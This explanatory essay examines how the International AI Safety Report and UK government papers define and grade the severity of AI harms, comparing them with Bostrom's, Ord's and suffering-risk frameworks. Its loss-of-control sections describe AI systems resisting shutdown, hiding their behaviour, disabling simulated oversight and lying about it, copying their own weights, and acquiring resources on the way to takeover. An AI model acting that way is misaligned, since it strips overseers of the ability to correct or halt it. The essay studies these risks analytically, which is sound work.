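# How the International AI Safety Report grades the severity of AI outcomes

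## What the report is and what it means to grade severity

The International AI Safety Report is a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, as today's chatbots and coding agents can. Independent researchers write it for governments. It describes what these systems can do, what harm could come from them and what techniques exist for managing the risks, but it does not recommend policies. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal.

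Governments read an assessment like this partly to decide which dangers to deal with first. To do that, they need to know how likely each danger is and how severe, meaning how bad it would be. Severity is hard to grade because bad outcomes differ in kind as well as in size. A million deaths are worse than a thousand. It is much less obvious how to rank outcomes that a death count would miss, such as a future in which nobody dies but people never again decide anything important, or one in which a great many beings are alive and wish they weren't.

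### From Bletchley Park to the second edition

In November 2023, the countries at the first AI Safety Summit, hosted by the UK at Bletchley Park, agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. According to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, the UK Government commissioned the work, and the secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), an interim edition, came out six months after the summit and was the work of 75 experts.

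The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) came out in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Its 96 contributors included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. They considered evidence published before 5 December 2024. Between that deadline and publication, OpenAI shared test results for its o3 model, which beat every earlier system on several hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note asking readers to keep these results in mind when reading the risk assessments.

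The Key Updates are short reports that appear between full editions. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, explained in the foreword to the first update that the field moves too quickly for one publication a year. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *First key update* (2025), dates that update to 15 October 2025. The update covered new capabilities and their implications for biological risks, cyber security and the oversight of AI systems. In November, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management.

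Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) then produced the second full edition, drawing on more than 100 experts and on evidence published before December 2025. It came out on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India later that month (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Its advisory panel has nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The panel comments on drafts, but the writing team has full discretion over the text.

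### Three classes of risk

All the editions sort risks into the same three classes. *Malicious use* covers harm that someone intends to cause with the help of AI. *Malfunctions* are failures that cause harm no user intends. *Systemic risks* come from the spread of AI through society and the economy, rather than from a single action by one model. The chapters under these headings have changed between editions.

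| Class | Chapters in the 2025 edition | Chapters in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
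| Systemic risks | Labour market; global divide in AI research; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

The report classifies risks by how the harm comes about, not by how bad it is. A chatbot inventing a legal precedent counts as a malfunction, and so does a scenario in which AI systems permanently escape human control. Voice-cloning fraud is in the same class as biological attack. The number of people a risk might hurt can therefore vary by several orders of magnitude within a class.

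The report went from thirteen chapters to eight because Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as issues that the 2025 edition addressed and the new one does not. The new edition also drops the chapters on the research divide and market concentration, which the footnote doesn't mention. Bengio writes in the foreword that the scope was narrowed because careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and because a narrower report would complement other efforts, including the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

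The 2026 report chose which risks to keep because they were new and the evidence on them was thin, not because they were the most severe. The 2025 report had listed the harms that were already well established: scams, sexual imagery made without consent, biased outputs, unreliable answers and violations of privacy. The 2026 report keeps scams, sexual imagery and unreliability but drops bias and privacy, and it is hard to see how a ranking by severity would produce that split. Still, with energy use and copyright also removed, a larger share of the remaining risks could in principle end in mass death or a permanent change in who runs the world.

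The report and the EU use the word "systemic" in different senses, as both editions note. In the EU's AI Act, a systemic risk is one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has a significant impact. Bengio and colleagues also quote the phrase "risks of large-scale harm". If a model helped somebody make a pathogen, the report would classify the case as malicious use, while a European regulator would treat it as systemic. The EU's term is closer to a grade of severity because it depends on the size of the harm, while the report's depends on how the harm arises.

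### A definition of risk, and no scale to go with it

In the 2025 glossary, Bengio and his co-writers define risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm" that arises from developing, deploying or using AI. The 2026 definition is only the quoted phrase.

The most common way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. If *p* is the probability of a harm and *s* its severity, the expected harm is *p* × *s*. Measured in deaths, a 1% chance of an attack that kills a million people is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths, the same as a disaster that is certain to kill 10,000. The International AI Safety Report does not commit to this formula, and "combination" would equally fit a chart with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Either way, somebody has to decide what *s* measures, and that decision greatly affects the result. If *s* counts deaths,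 a future in which nobody dies early scores zero at every probability, however bad it is in other respects.

Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report defines severity in its glossary or supplies a scale for it. Instead, the report describes tools that other people use. One is the risk matrix, a grid that sorts risks by likelihood and potential impact. The 2025 edition gives examples from banks that assess credit risk and companies that assess risks to their supply chains. The 2026 edition adds that some AI developers include basic matrices in their Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, the documents in which a company describes how it plans to manage the risks of more capable models. It also lists risk tiers, which are limits that trigger some action once a model crosses them. Any grade in the main findings comes from another source, as when the 2025 edition reports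 that one AI company had raised its assessment of biological risk from "low" to "medium" on the company's own scale.

There are good reasons not to use a severity scale. The International AI Safety Report says that researchers often disagree about how likely or severe the risks are, and it lists this among the main difficulties for policymakers who have to set priorities. It contrasts AI with nuclear power, where some regulators require operators to estimate the probability of particular accidents and keep it below a fixed limit. Nobody can yet do this for general-purpose AI with any confidence. A scale also involves value judgements, and the report's mandate is to summarise science and stay out of policy.

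Uncertainty about how bad an outcome will be doesn't rule out having terms for severity. Seismologists have a magnitude scale even though they cannot say when the next large earthquake will come. The report's lack of such terms is awkward because Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 summary that governments initiated it so that institutions could act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of the risks, which requires at least ranking them. The conclusion of the 2025 edition gives large-scale unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and humanity losing control over AI as examples of what the worst outcomes might bring, without ranking them.

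The 2025 glossary defines a *hazard* as anything that could cause harm, and gives four examples of harm: death, injury, disruption to society and damage to the environment. The 2026 glossary lists just loss of life and injury, both harms to the body. These are only examples, and nothing in the text suggests that other harms no longer count, but the lists are about as close as either glossary comes to saying what harm is.

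### How one outcome can be worse than another

Bad outcomes differ most obviously in how many people they affect. The 2025 International AI Safety Report raises this when it discusses single points of failure. If hospitals and banks all run on a handful of AI systems, a bug in one of them affects everyone who depends on it at the same time.

Severity also depends on how much each person suffers. A fraud may take someone's savings and a pathogen may take their life. Comparing a small loss for a billion people with the deaths of a thousand requires a common measure of harm. Health economists use one when they count the years of healthy life lost to different diseases. The International AI Safety Report has no such measure, and its writers would have trouble agreeing on one.

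Persistence is how long a harm lasts and how hard it is to stop or reverse. A permanent harm can outweigh a much larger temporary one because it keeps accumulating. The report notes that once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall all the copies. It warns that the effects of a flaw in a widely used system can be "practically irreversible". Its definition of loss of control also depends on whether people can regain control.

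Who is harmed also matters. In a passage on risk management, the International AI Safety Report acknowledges that "risk" and "safety" are contentious concepts because they leave open whose safety is in question. The passage is referring to communities and experts whom developers fail to consult. But people not yet born may also count, and so may animals. If AI systems could ever suffer, they would count too, and there could be a great many of them.

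Finally, outcomes differ in what is lost. Death, pain and poverty are familiar losses. The 2026 edition also has a chapter on human autonomy, which Bengio and colleagues define as the capacity to form one's own beliefs and goals and act on them, with meaningful options available. They also define a collective version. A society could lose that capacity with no rise in its rates of death or depression, so a severity scale in units of health would not register the loss.

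### Bostrom's grid

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known scheme for classifying such differences in his 2002 paper "Existential Risks". He described a risk by its scope (the size of the group in danger), its intensity (how badly it would harm each member of the group) and its probability. He left probability aside for the moment and arranged scope and intensity in a grid. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable.

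Bostrom was interested in the remaining cell, global and terminal. He used "terminal" to cover both annihilation and harm that leaves people permanently unable to live anything like the life they aspire to. His examples for a single person were death, severe brain damage and a lifetime in prison. For a people, he mentioned genocide and permanent enslavement. His *existential risks* therefore threaten either to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

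Bostrom revised the grid in 2013, in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority". The second axis became *severity*, with three levels. An imperceptible harm is barely noticeable, an endurable one does significant damage without ruining quality of life altogether, and a crushing one causes death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Severity here is narrower than in ordinary use because it leaves out how many people are affected. Scope gained two levels above "global": trans-generational, for harms that affect humanity for numerous generations, and pan-generational, for those that affect all or almost all future generations. Existential risks became those that are at least pan-generational and at least crushing. Bostrom also added a higher level to each axis in brackets, "cosmic" for scope and "hellish" for severity.

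The new rows separate disasters that the old grid grouped together, for a reason that goes back to Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. But he held that the difference between 99% and 100% was very much greater, because survivors could rebuild, and their descendants might have a history far longer than the few thousand years of civilisation so far. Not everyone accepts this. If only people alive now matter, the last 1% adds some 80 million deaths to about eight billion, which is terrible but not a different order of harm. The upper rows of Bostrom's grid matter much less to someone who holds this view.

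### Kinds of catastrophe: Ord, and Althaus and Gloor

Existential catastrophe is in one corner of the grid, and philosophers have since divided it into types. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and sorts them by the state of the world that gets locked in. The simplest is *extinction*. In an *unrecoverable collapse*, people survive, but civilisation has fallen everywhere and they can never rebuild it. In an *unrecoverable dystopia*, civilisation survives but is permanently stuck in a form with little or no value.

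Ord further divides the dystopias by who wants them. In the first kind, nobody wants the world they live in, but it came about because everyone pursued their own interests. In the second, a small group forces it on everyone else, as a global totalitarian state would. In the third, most people want the world they have but are wrong about it, for instance because they never recognise a great injustice on which it rests. This third kind makes it harder to grade severity by asking the people affected.

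Unlike the report's three classes, Ord's scheme sorts outcomes by result, regardless of cause. But because it measures loss by what humanity fails to become, every world that has lost nearly all its potential ranks near the bottom. An empty Earth, a drab and stagnant one, and one full of torture therefore rank close together, though most people would say they differ in severity.

"Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering", a 2016 essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor for the Foundational Research Institute, introduces a term for even worse outcomes. By its definition, a suffering risk, or s-risk, is the danger that something will cause an astronomical amount of suffering, far more than there has been in the Earth's whole history. This definition compares an outcome with past and present suffering, whereas Ord compares it with the future humanity might have had. All the wars, famines and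 diseases in history put together fall below the essay's threshold. Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda for the same institute, by then renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk, instead judges whether suffering is significant relative to the amount expected in the future. This avoids a problem with the older definition, under which a civilisation might pass the threshold just by being large enough.

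Existential risks and suffering risks do not always overlap. Painless human extinction would end humanity's potential without causing any suffering. If humanity instead flourished across the galaxy but depended on the labour of a huge number of miserable minds, its potential would arguably be intact, yet the suffering would exceed anything in history. The definition of a suffering risk does not require the victims to be human.

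### Four test outcomes

These four invented cases help show which outcomes a severity scale can tell apart. They leave out how each outcome came about and how likely it is.

- **Outcome A.** An attack in one part of the world kills a million people. Society recovers within a generation.
- **Outcome B.** Humanity dies out.
- **Outcome C.** Everyone lives, and so do their descendants, but humanity permanently loses its say over its own future.
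- **Outcome D.** A vast population, far larger than today's, lives in misery that lasts for as long as anyone can foresee.

| Outcome | Bostrom's 2002 grid | Bostrom's 2013 grid | Ord's division | Suffering risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Local; endurable for the society, terminal for the dead | Local, crushing | None of the three | No |
| B | Global, terminal | Pan-generational, crushing | Extinction | No |
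| C | Global, terminal | Pan-generational; crushing or endurable | Unrecoverable dystopia | No |
| D | Global, terminal | Pan-generational or cosmic, hellish | Unrecoverable dystopia, in most versions | Yes |

Some of these placements are open to argument. A's severity depends on which group is considered at risk. Losing a million people is endurable for a society that rebuilds, but the 2013 grid counts death as crushing, so it grades A by the harm to those who die. A million people is about one in eight thousand of those now alive, so B is about eight thousand times as bad as A if we count only deaths among them. On Bostrom's view, and on Parfit's, that figure leaves out most of the difference, because B also prevents later generations from existing.

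C is the hard case. By the 2002 definition it looks terminal, since people who can never again choose their own course have lost much of the life they might aspire to. But in 2013 Bostrom tied the crushing level to death or a drastic fall in quality of life, and C leaves quality of life open. Suppose that whoever or whatever is in charge keeps people healthy, entertained and safe, and that they might even report being happier than their grandparents were. Their loss is then pan-generational in scope but perhaps only endurable for each of them, which puts C outside the existential cell. Yet C still seems to fit Bostrom's verbal definition, which includes drastic damage to humanity's potential for desirable development. Ord's dystopia category raises a similar problem. C belongs there if self-government is a large part of what made the future worth having, but much less clearly if it isn't.

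D shares its 2002 cell with B and C, so the three count as equally bad on that version of the grid. In the 2013 version, D belongs in the bracketed column beyond "crushing". Its row depends on who the sufferers are. Bostrom defined his levels of scope in terms of people and human generations, so if the population in D consists of animals or digital minds, none of the levels up to pan-generational applies. Only "cosmic", which he left in brackets, might fit. Where D belongs in Ord's division also depends on who suffers. If the sufferers are human, D is fairly clearly an unrecoverable dystopia. If they are not, and the humans alongside them are doing well, D counts as one only if nonhuman suffering can spoil humanity's potential.

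## How the report defines and grades loss of control

The International AI Safety Report discusses human extinction in its chapter on loss of control, which covers AI systems that people can no longer steer or stop. The chapter appears in the interim edition of May 2024 and the full editions of 2025 and 2026. Each version opens with a "key information" box with a definition and a summary of expert opinion. Most changes between editions are small, but some affect which outcomes a reader would count as severe.

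| | Interim edition, 2024 | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for loss of control | Society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents | Systems operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path" to regaining it | In the chapter, regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible"; in the summary and glossary, there is "no clear path" |
| Worst outcome | "Catastrophic harm to humans" | Marginalisation or extinction of humanity | Marginalisation or extinction in the key information; extinction alone in the body |
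| Expert views on likelihood | Implausible; likely; low, but worth considering | Implausible; likely; modest, but worth attention | Implausible; likely enough to merit attention |

### The definition as a threshold

The 2025 International AI Safety Report defines a loss of control scenario as one in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". It defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it acts in unwanted ways. An event therefore counts as loss of control only if nobody can adjust or halt the system and nobody can see how to regain that ability. This definition sets a threshold, and the report does not further grade the events that cross it.

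Three invented examples show what counts as loss of control. Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's patient records, and the staff switch it off within the hour. Patients may die, but this isn't loss of control, because the staff could stop the agent. If a program copies itself to thousands of servers faster than anyone can remove it, and uses them to mine cryptocurrency, that is loss of control, even though the main harm is higher electricity bills. A terrorist group using an AI system to design a pathogen that kills millions of people wouldn't count, because the group controlled the system throughout.

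The 2025 definition requires that AI systems be outside "anyone's" control. If a dictator used AI to rule the world permanently, nearly everybody would have lost their say over the future, but this would not count as loss of control because the dictator could still halt the systems. The interim definition might have covered this case, because there Bengio asked whether *society* could still constrain the systems, and society could be unable to constrain an AI that the dictator still controlled.

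The interim definition also mentions harm, but only hypothetically. Under it, society can't constrain the agents "even if it becomes clear they are causing harm", so a scenario would count even if the agents did no harm. Bengio explicitly adds that a lack of control is "not intrinsically harmful", though it significantly increases the risk of various harms.

The 2025 definition suggests that loss of control may last a long time, since nobody can see how to end it, but it doesn't specify how much damage would result. Suppose that uncontrolled systems do a constant amount of harm *h* each year for *T* years, for a total of *h* × *T*. If *h* is zero, the total is zero however long the episode lasts. If *h* is a thousand deaths and *T* is 500, the total is 500,000 deaths, half the toll of the attack in Outcome A.

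### From "no clear path" to "extremely costly or impossible"

In the 2026 chapter, Bengio and colleagues changed the second test to require that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". An event can meet one version of the test but not the other, even though the wordings are similar.

The 2025 and 2026 wordings classify some hypothetical cases differently. In one case, everyone knows that people could regain control of some AI systems by shutting down every large data centre in the world for a month, but many people would die because hospitals, banks and electricity grids depend on the data centres. This arguably isn't a loss of control scenario by the 2025 wording, because there is a clear path to regaining control, but it is one by the 2026 wording, because that path is extremely costly. In another case, engineers have no idea how to stop a system, but it has an undiscovered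 flaw that would let them retake it in an afternoon. The 2025 wording covers this case until somebody finds the flaw, while the 2026 wording probably doesn't cover it, because regaining control wouldn't be extremely costly.

The 2025 definition depends on whether people know of a workable plan for recovery, while the 2026 definition depends on how costly recovery would be. Bengio and colleagues don't specify whether "extremely costly" refers to money, lives or years without the internet, or how much is extreme. Anyone applying the 2026 definition therefore has to judge how severe the recovery measures would be before deciding whether an event counts as loss of control.

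The phrase "no clear path to regaining control" still appears in the executive summary and glossary of the 2026 edition, and the chapter doesn't mention the difference. A minister who reads the summary and an adviser who reads the chapter could disagree about the data centre case and both quote the report in support.

In the body of the chapter, Bengio and colleagues also write that they focus on "particularly severe scenarios where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible". But by their own definition, every loss of control scenario has this feature, so it can't pick out the severe ones. The sentence makes more sense if there are also milder losses of control, from which people recover easily, and if difficulty of recovery makes a case severe. But then persistence measures severity, and the cryptocurrency program counts as particularly severe. *The Loss of Control Playbook*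 (2025), a review that found no common definition of the term, divides such cases into grades instead.

### "The marginalisation or extinction of humanity"

Both full editions use the same sentence to describe how severe the outcomes could be after control is lost. It says that some scenarios would be worse than others and that a number of experts take seriously outcomes "as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". The interim chapter has no equivalent sentence. In that chapter, Bengio mentions researchers who have explored how AI agents might do catastrophic harm, especially if people were an obstacle to the agents' goals, and extinction appears only in a quotation.

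Marginalisation, unlike extinction, needs a definition, but neither edition gives one, either in the chapter or in the 2026 glossary. In ordinary use, a marginalised group is one that others have pushed to the edge of a society. It has less influence than it should, but it usually has some and may gain more later. Applied to all of humanity, the word could cover anything from prosperous people lightly governed by machines that occasionally consult them to people surviving in a few places where the land has no other use. It also doesn't specify whether the condition is permanent.

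The phrase does not rank its two outcomes either. "As severe as A or B" could mean that A and B are about equally bad, that B is worse than A, or only that experts disagree about which to expect. Most readers will probably assume that extinction is worse because everyone dies. But someone who thinks that a permanently powerless humanity has lost nearly everything that mattered might consider the two almost equally bad, as Toby Ord does when he classes both unrecoverable dystopia and extinction as existential catastrophes. The wording is compatible with both views, which makes it easier for a hundred contributors to accept but not very useful for setting priorities.

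The 2025 chapter pairs marginalisation with extinction four times. The 2026 chapter does so once, in the key information box. In the body, Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find "outcomes as extreme as the extinction of humanity" plausible, while others consider "such catastrophic outcomes" implausible, but they no longer mention marginalisation. This needn't mean that they thought it less likely or less bad, since a writer who wants an example of an extreme outcome will naturally choose the most extreme one. But the argument and references are in the body, and a reader who starts there learns of only one terrible outcome, human extinction. The possibility that people survive without being in charge appears only in the key information box, where marginalisation is left undefined.

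### The 2025 passage on consequences

The 2025 edition has one paragraph on what might follow from loss of control, the fullest discussion of the subject in any edition.

Some researchers argue that a sufficiently severe loss of control could lead to marginalisation or extinction, much as human control over the environment "has threatened other species". The comparison makes the idea easier to grasp because the harm doesn't require malice. Farmers who cleared a forest didn't usually hate the animals in it. They wanted the land, and the animals couldn't stop them. Marginalisation might resemble the situation of mountain gorillas, which survive in a few protected forests because people have decided to protect them.

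The comparison is limited as evidence because other species had no part in designing humans, whereas developers choose how to train an AI system and can test it before release. It is also selective, since "marginalised or extinct" doesn't describe the situation of chickens very well. They are in no danger of extinction, and there are more than 20 billion of them because people control their lives from hatching to slaughter.

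The 2025 report next quotes a statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published in May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Several hundred AI researchers and developers signed the statement, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The report omits the rest of the sentence, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", which makes a rough comparison of severity, or at least of priority. The interim edition cut the quotation at the same point.

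However, the two editions describe the statement differently. In the interim edition, Bengio notes that the signatories did not explicitly refer to loss of control. The 2025 edition drops this caveat and lists loss of control "among the concerns" that led people to sign. That is very likely true of many signatories, but readers can't confirm it from the statement, which doesn't mention how AI might cause extinction. The statement also doesn't mention marginalisation, so it supports at most the part of the accompanying phrase about extinction.

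The 2025 International AI Safety Report says that losing control would not necessarily be catastrophic. It compares the situation to computer viruses, which have long been able to spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without the internet collapsing. The interim edition used the same analogy, which shows that a loss of control can be permanent without being a disaster.

The example of computer viruses shows less about advanced AI, because a virus doesn't make plans and can't work out why people keep deleting it. The systems that worry researchers could do both. The internet's survival is also a low standard, since the internet kept working in 2017 while the WannaCry worm spread around the world and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

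At the end of the passage, the report says that researchers have described the pathways from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". Its definition stops at the moment when people lose control, so judging severity depends on the steps between that moment and an outcome such as extinction. For example, a system might avoid shutdown, acquire money and computing power, and then treat people as an obstacle. Each step might fail, and a different sequence might end in marginalisation. Without more detail, readers cannot reliably tell which outcome is typical and which is extreme.

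The 2025 International AI Safety Report also says that AI could have catastrophic consequences without any loss of control, for instance through malicious use. Together, these points mean that loss of control is neither enough for a catastrophe nor necessary for one. Knowing whether an event counts as loss of control therefore gives a reader only limited information about how bad it would be.

### What replaced it in 2026

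The 2026 edition has no passage on consequences. The species, the extinction statement and the viruses are all gone, and so is the sentence about broad strokes, although Bengio and colleagues still list a lack of detailed threat modelling among the gaps in the evidence. They discuss severity in a section on *deployment environments*, meaning what people use a system for and the technical and institutional setting in which it runs. Three features of that environment influence how severe a loss of control could be:

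- *Criticality* is the importance of whatever the system interacts with. Energy grids, financial systems and cloud computing platforms are critical.
- *Access* covers the resources and channels through which the system can affect the world, such as the internet, software tools or conversations with users.
- *Permissions* are the actions that people have authorised the system to take, such as running code, moving money or opening accounts.

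These have a practical advantage over marginalisation and extinction because people can check them. A company can quickly find out whether its AI agent has permission to make payments. Governments can also act on them, and Bengio and colleagues list rules on access and permissions among the decisions policymakers face.

These factors are causes of severity, and listing them is a poor substitute for describing the result. An uncontrolled system that runs an electricity grid could do more damage on its first day than one that answers questions about parcel deliveries. Knowing what a system controls therefore helps to estimate the scale of the damage, but not whether it would consist of deaths, poverty or a lasting transfer of power. For example, cloud platforms and power stations are both critical, but losing them would hurt people in quite different ways.

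Bengio and colleagues point out that a system with access to cloud infrastructure has opportunities to replicate itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. It could create new computing resources or copy its own weights to other machines. This affects how likely people are to lose control and how hard it would be to stop the system afterwards, more than the size of the harm. It may well make the outcome worse, but mainly by making it last longer.

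### Active and passive loss of control

The 2025 edition distinguishes between active and passive loss of control. It is *active* when AI systems themselves undermine human control, for instance by concealing their behaviour or resisting shutdown, and *passive* when people hand over important decisions and stop overseeing them effectively.

Active loss of control can be deliberate. Somebody might instruct a system to resist interference because they want to do harm, or because they think AI ought to take over. The 2025 report quotes a founding figure of modern machine learning who argued that "we should not resist succession" by AI. A person with this view may agree with others about what would happen but not consider it severe. The 2026 report is milder, and refers to people who believe that reducing human control over AI is desirable and to users who might want to free a system because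 they have become attached to it.

Most researchers worry more about active loss that nobody intends. It could happen because a system is *misaligned*, meaning it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what people want. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned to go there rather than to collect the coin. A much more capable system with the wrong goal would also have a reason to avoid shutdown, since it couldn't achieve the goal once switched off. Some mathematical models support this reasoning, though the 2025 edition cautions that important ones assume, unrealistically, that every way of generalising from training is equally likely.

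Passive loss of control requires no such conflict. Suppose a bank lets an AI system approve loans, and the system does the job well. After a few years it makes decisions too quickly for anyone to check, and the staff who could have checked them have left. Other banks do the same because they can't compete otherwise. The 2025 report describes these mechanisms: decisions too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, excessive trust in the system, and competitive pressure to delegate.

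Both full editions then concentrate on active loss of control. The 2025 edition explains that researchers discuss it more and that passive scenarios have had "particularly limited study". This is reasonable for a review of existing research, but the emphasis reflects how much attention each kind has received, not which would be worse. A passive loss of control could also leave humanity permanently powerless, and it might be harder to notice as it happened.

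The 2026 chapter on loss of control almost entirely drops the passive kind. A footnote distinguishes it from the active kind and adds that the chapter on human autonomy, which is mostly about AI's effects on individual users, partly discusses "similar scenarios". The report classes human autonomy under systemic risks and loss of control under malfunctions. The same outcome, in which people no longer decide important matters, can therefore come under different headings depending on whether AI systems took control or people gave it up.

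The definitions are also not fully consistent. The 2026 glossary defines passive loss of control as a scenario in which broad adoption of AI "undermines human control" through over-reliance. Unlike the glossary's definition of a loss of control scenario, this one has no condition about how hard it would be to recover, so a passive loss may not meet the broader definition. It is debatable whether people have lost control if they could easily resume oversight but don't.

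Competition makes the question harder. Every bank can see how to take decisions back from its AI system, but the first to do it would lose its customers to the others. The path to regaining control is clear but extremely costly. Passive loss of control therefore fits the new wording in the 2026 chapter better than the old wording, which is awkward because that chapter sets passive loss of control aside.

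### Disputed likelihood and "high potential severity"

None of the three editions gives a probability for loss of control or says how many experts hold each view. The interim edition reports that some experts find loss of control implausible, others think it likely, and some see it as a low-likelihood risk that deserves consideration because of its high severity. The 2025 edition keeps the same three views but changes "low" to "modest" and limits the question to the next several years.

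In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe only two camps. Some experts consider the scenarios implausible, and others think them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention due to their high potential severity". The second camp now combines those who expect loss of control with those who think it fairly unlikely but alarming. These opinions are very different, because people who think a disaster is probable don't need an argument about its severity to take an interest in it.

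People who consider the risk small do need the argument, which multiplies probability by severity. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as Outcome A, so a one-in-8,000 chance of extinction has about the same expected death toll as the certainty of Outcome A. Few governments would ignore an attack that was certain to kill a million people. The argument is even stronger for those who, like Parfit, also count the generations who would never live.

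One objection is that the same reasoning could justify attention to almost any scenario with a bad enough outcome. If nobody can say whether the probability is one in ten or one in ten billion, multiplying it by eight billion deaths is of little use. The 2026 phrase "sufficiently likely" partly answers this objection, because it implies that severity counts only once a scenario is credible. But the phrase doesn't specify how likely is sufficient, which is what the two camps disagree about.

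The argument also works much better for extinction than for marginalisation, because a death count would miss marginalisation however likely it is. Including marginalisation requires a judgement about how bad it is to lose control over the future, which the phrase "high potential severity" does not specify.

The 2026 chapter is the first to state that experts disagree about severity as well as likelihood. But the sceptics' reasons that Bengio and colleagues report are all about likelihood: AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The chapter includes no argument that people might lose control and life might go on much as before. Both earlier editions made that argument with a computer virus analogy, which the 2026 edition cut along with the passage on consequences.

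### What current systems could do

All three editions say that the AI systems of their time could not bring about loss of control. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues based this conclusion on evidence from before December 2025. Researchers had seen some of the relevant behaviour in laboratories. When they told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to a new server. But models usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and they couldn't reliably complete other steps that self-replication would require, such as passing an identity check to rent cloud computing.

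The finding was a judgement about the systems of 2025. It also rested on the fact that AI agents "reliably fail on longer tasks", though Bengio and colleagues noted that the length of task agents could handle had been doubling about every seven months. By December 2026 the strongest agents could complete software jobs that would take a skilled programmer more than a day, so this reason for the finding is out of date. The finding may still hold, because loss of control would require several capabilities in combination, over long periods and outside the laboratory.

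### The four test outcomes

The four outcomes in the previous section leave out causes, so whether they involve loss of control depends partly on how they happen. If terrorists carry out the attack in Outcome A and stay in control of their AI system, a million people die without any loss of control. If an uncontrolled system kills the same number, the event may cross the threshold, but the phrase about severity places it only somewhere below marginalisation and extinction, and so doesn't distinguish it from a large electricity bill.

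Outcome B, in which humanity dies out, is the easiest of the four to place. Both full editions name it, and it is the only one that the body of the 2026 chapter mentions.

Marginalisation is the closest term for Outcome C, in which everyone lives but humanity permanently loses its say over its own future. The fit is weak because marginalisation might not be permanent or complete, as C is. The definition of loss of control adds that people would have no clear path to regaining control of the AI systems, but that is still less severe than never again deciding anything important. If a human dictator holds the power in C, the outcome isn't loss of control. The body text of the 2026 report has no term for C.

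No edition's chapter includes outcome D, a vast population living in misery for as long as anyone can foresee. If the sufferers are human, they could accurately be called marginalised, in the sense that they have little influence over how they are treated, but the word leaves out nearly everything that makes D terrible. If the sufferers are animals or digital minds and the people alongside them are doing well, neither "marginalised" nor "extinct" describes humanity.

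## How UK government papers grade AI harm

The UK government began describing the severity of AI risks before it commissioned the International AI Safety Report. In October 2023, it published three papers to inform discussions at the upcoming Bletchley summit. They describe bad outcomes in words. The government also has a numerical scale of severity in its National Risk Register, a public list of emergencies that could strike the country. Each level corresponds to a range of deaths, which makes the scale far more exact than anything in the International AI Safety Report.

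### Giving control away

The main paper of the three is *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Yoshua Bengio was on the panel that reviewed it. It sorts risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Under loss of control, it separates people handing control to AI (passive) from AI systems taking control (active), though it doesn't use those names. Passive loss of control could make the active kind easier, since a system that already makes many of the decisions has fewer left to take over. Each kind has its own section, so the passive kind gets more attention than in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

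The UK government described the handover of control from people to AI as already under way. Organisations use AI systems that cause unexpected harm, such as medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients, and they keep using them because the systems are cheaper than people or at least as good. As the economy comes to depend on AI, restoring human control gets more expensive. AI systems may then steer society against its long-term interests without any developer intending it. Many people might notice this and still find it hard to stop, a problem the paper compares to climate change.

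The outcome in this account could occur without any deaths. It is fairly close to Outcome C, the permanent loss of humanity's say over its own future, although "difficult to stop" is weaker than "permanent".

AI systems could take control only if they were disposed to do so and capable enough to overcome people's countermeasures. The government judged that 2023 systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, such as manipulation and hacking, but were not capable enough to pose a significant risk.

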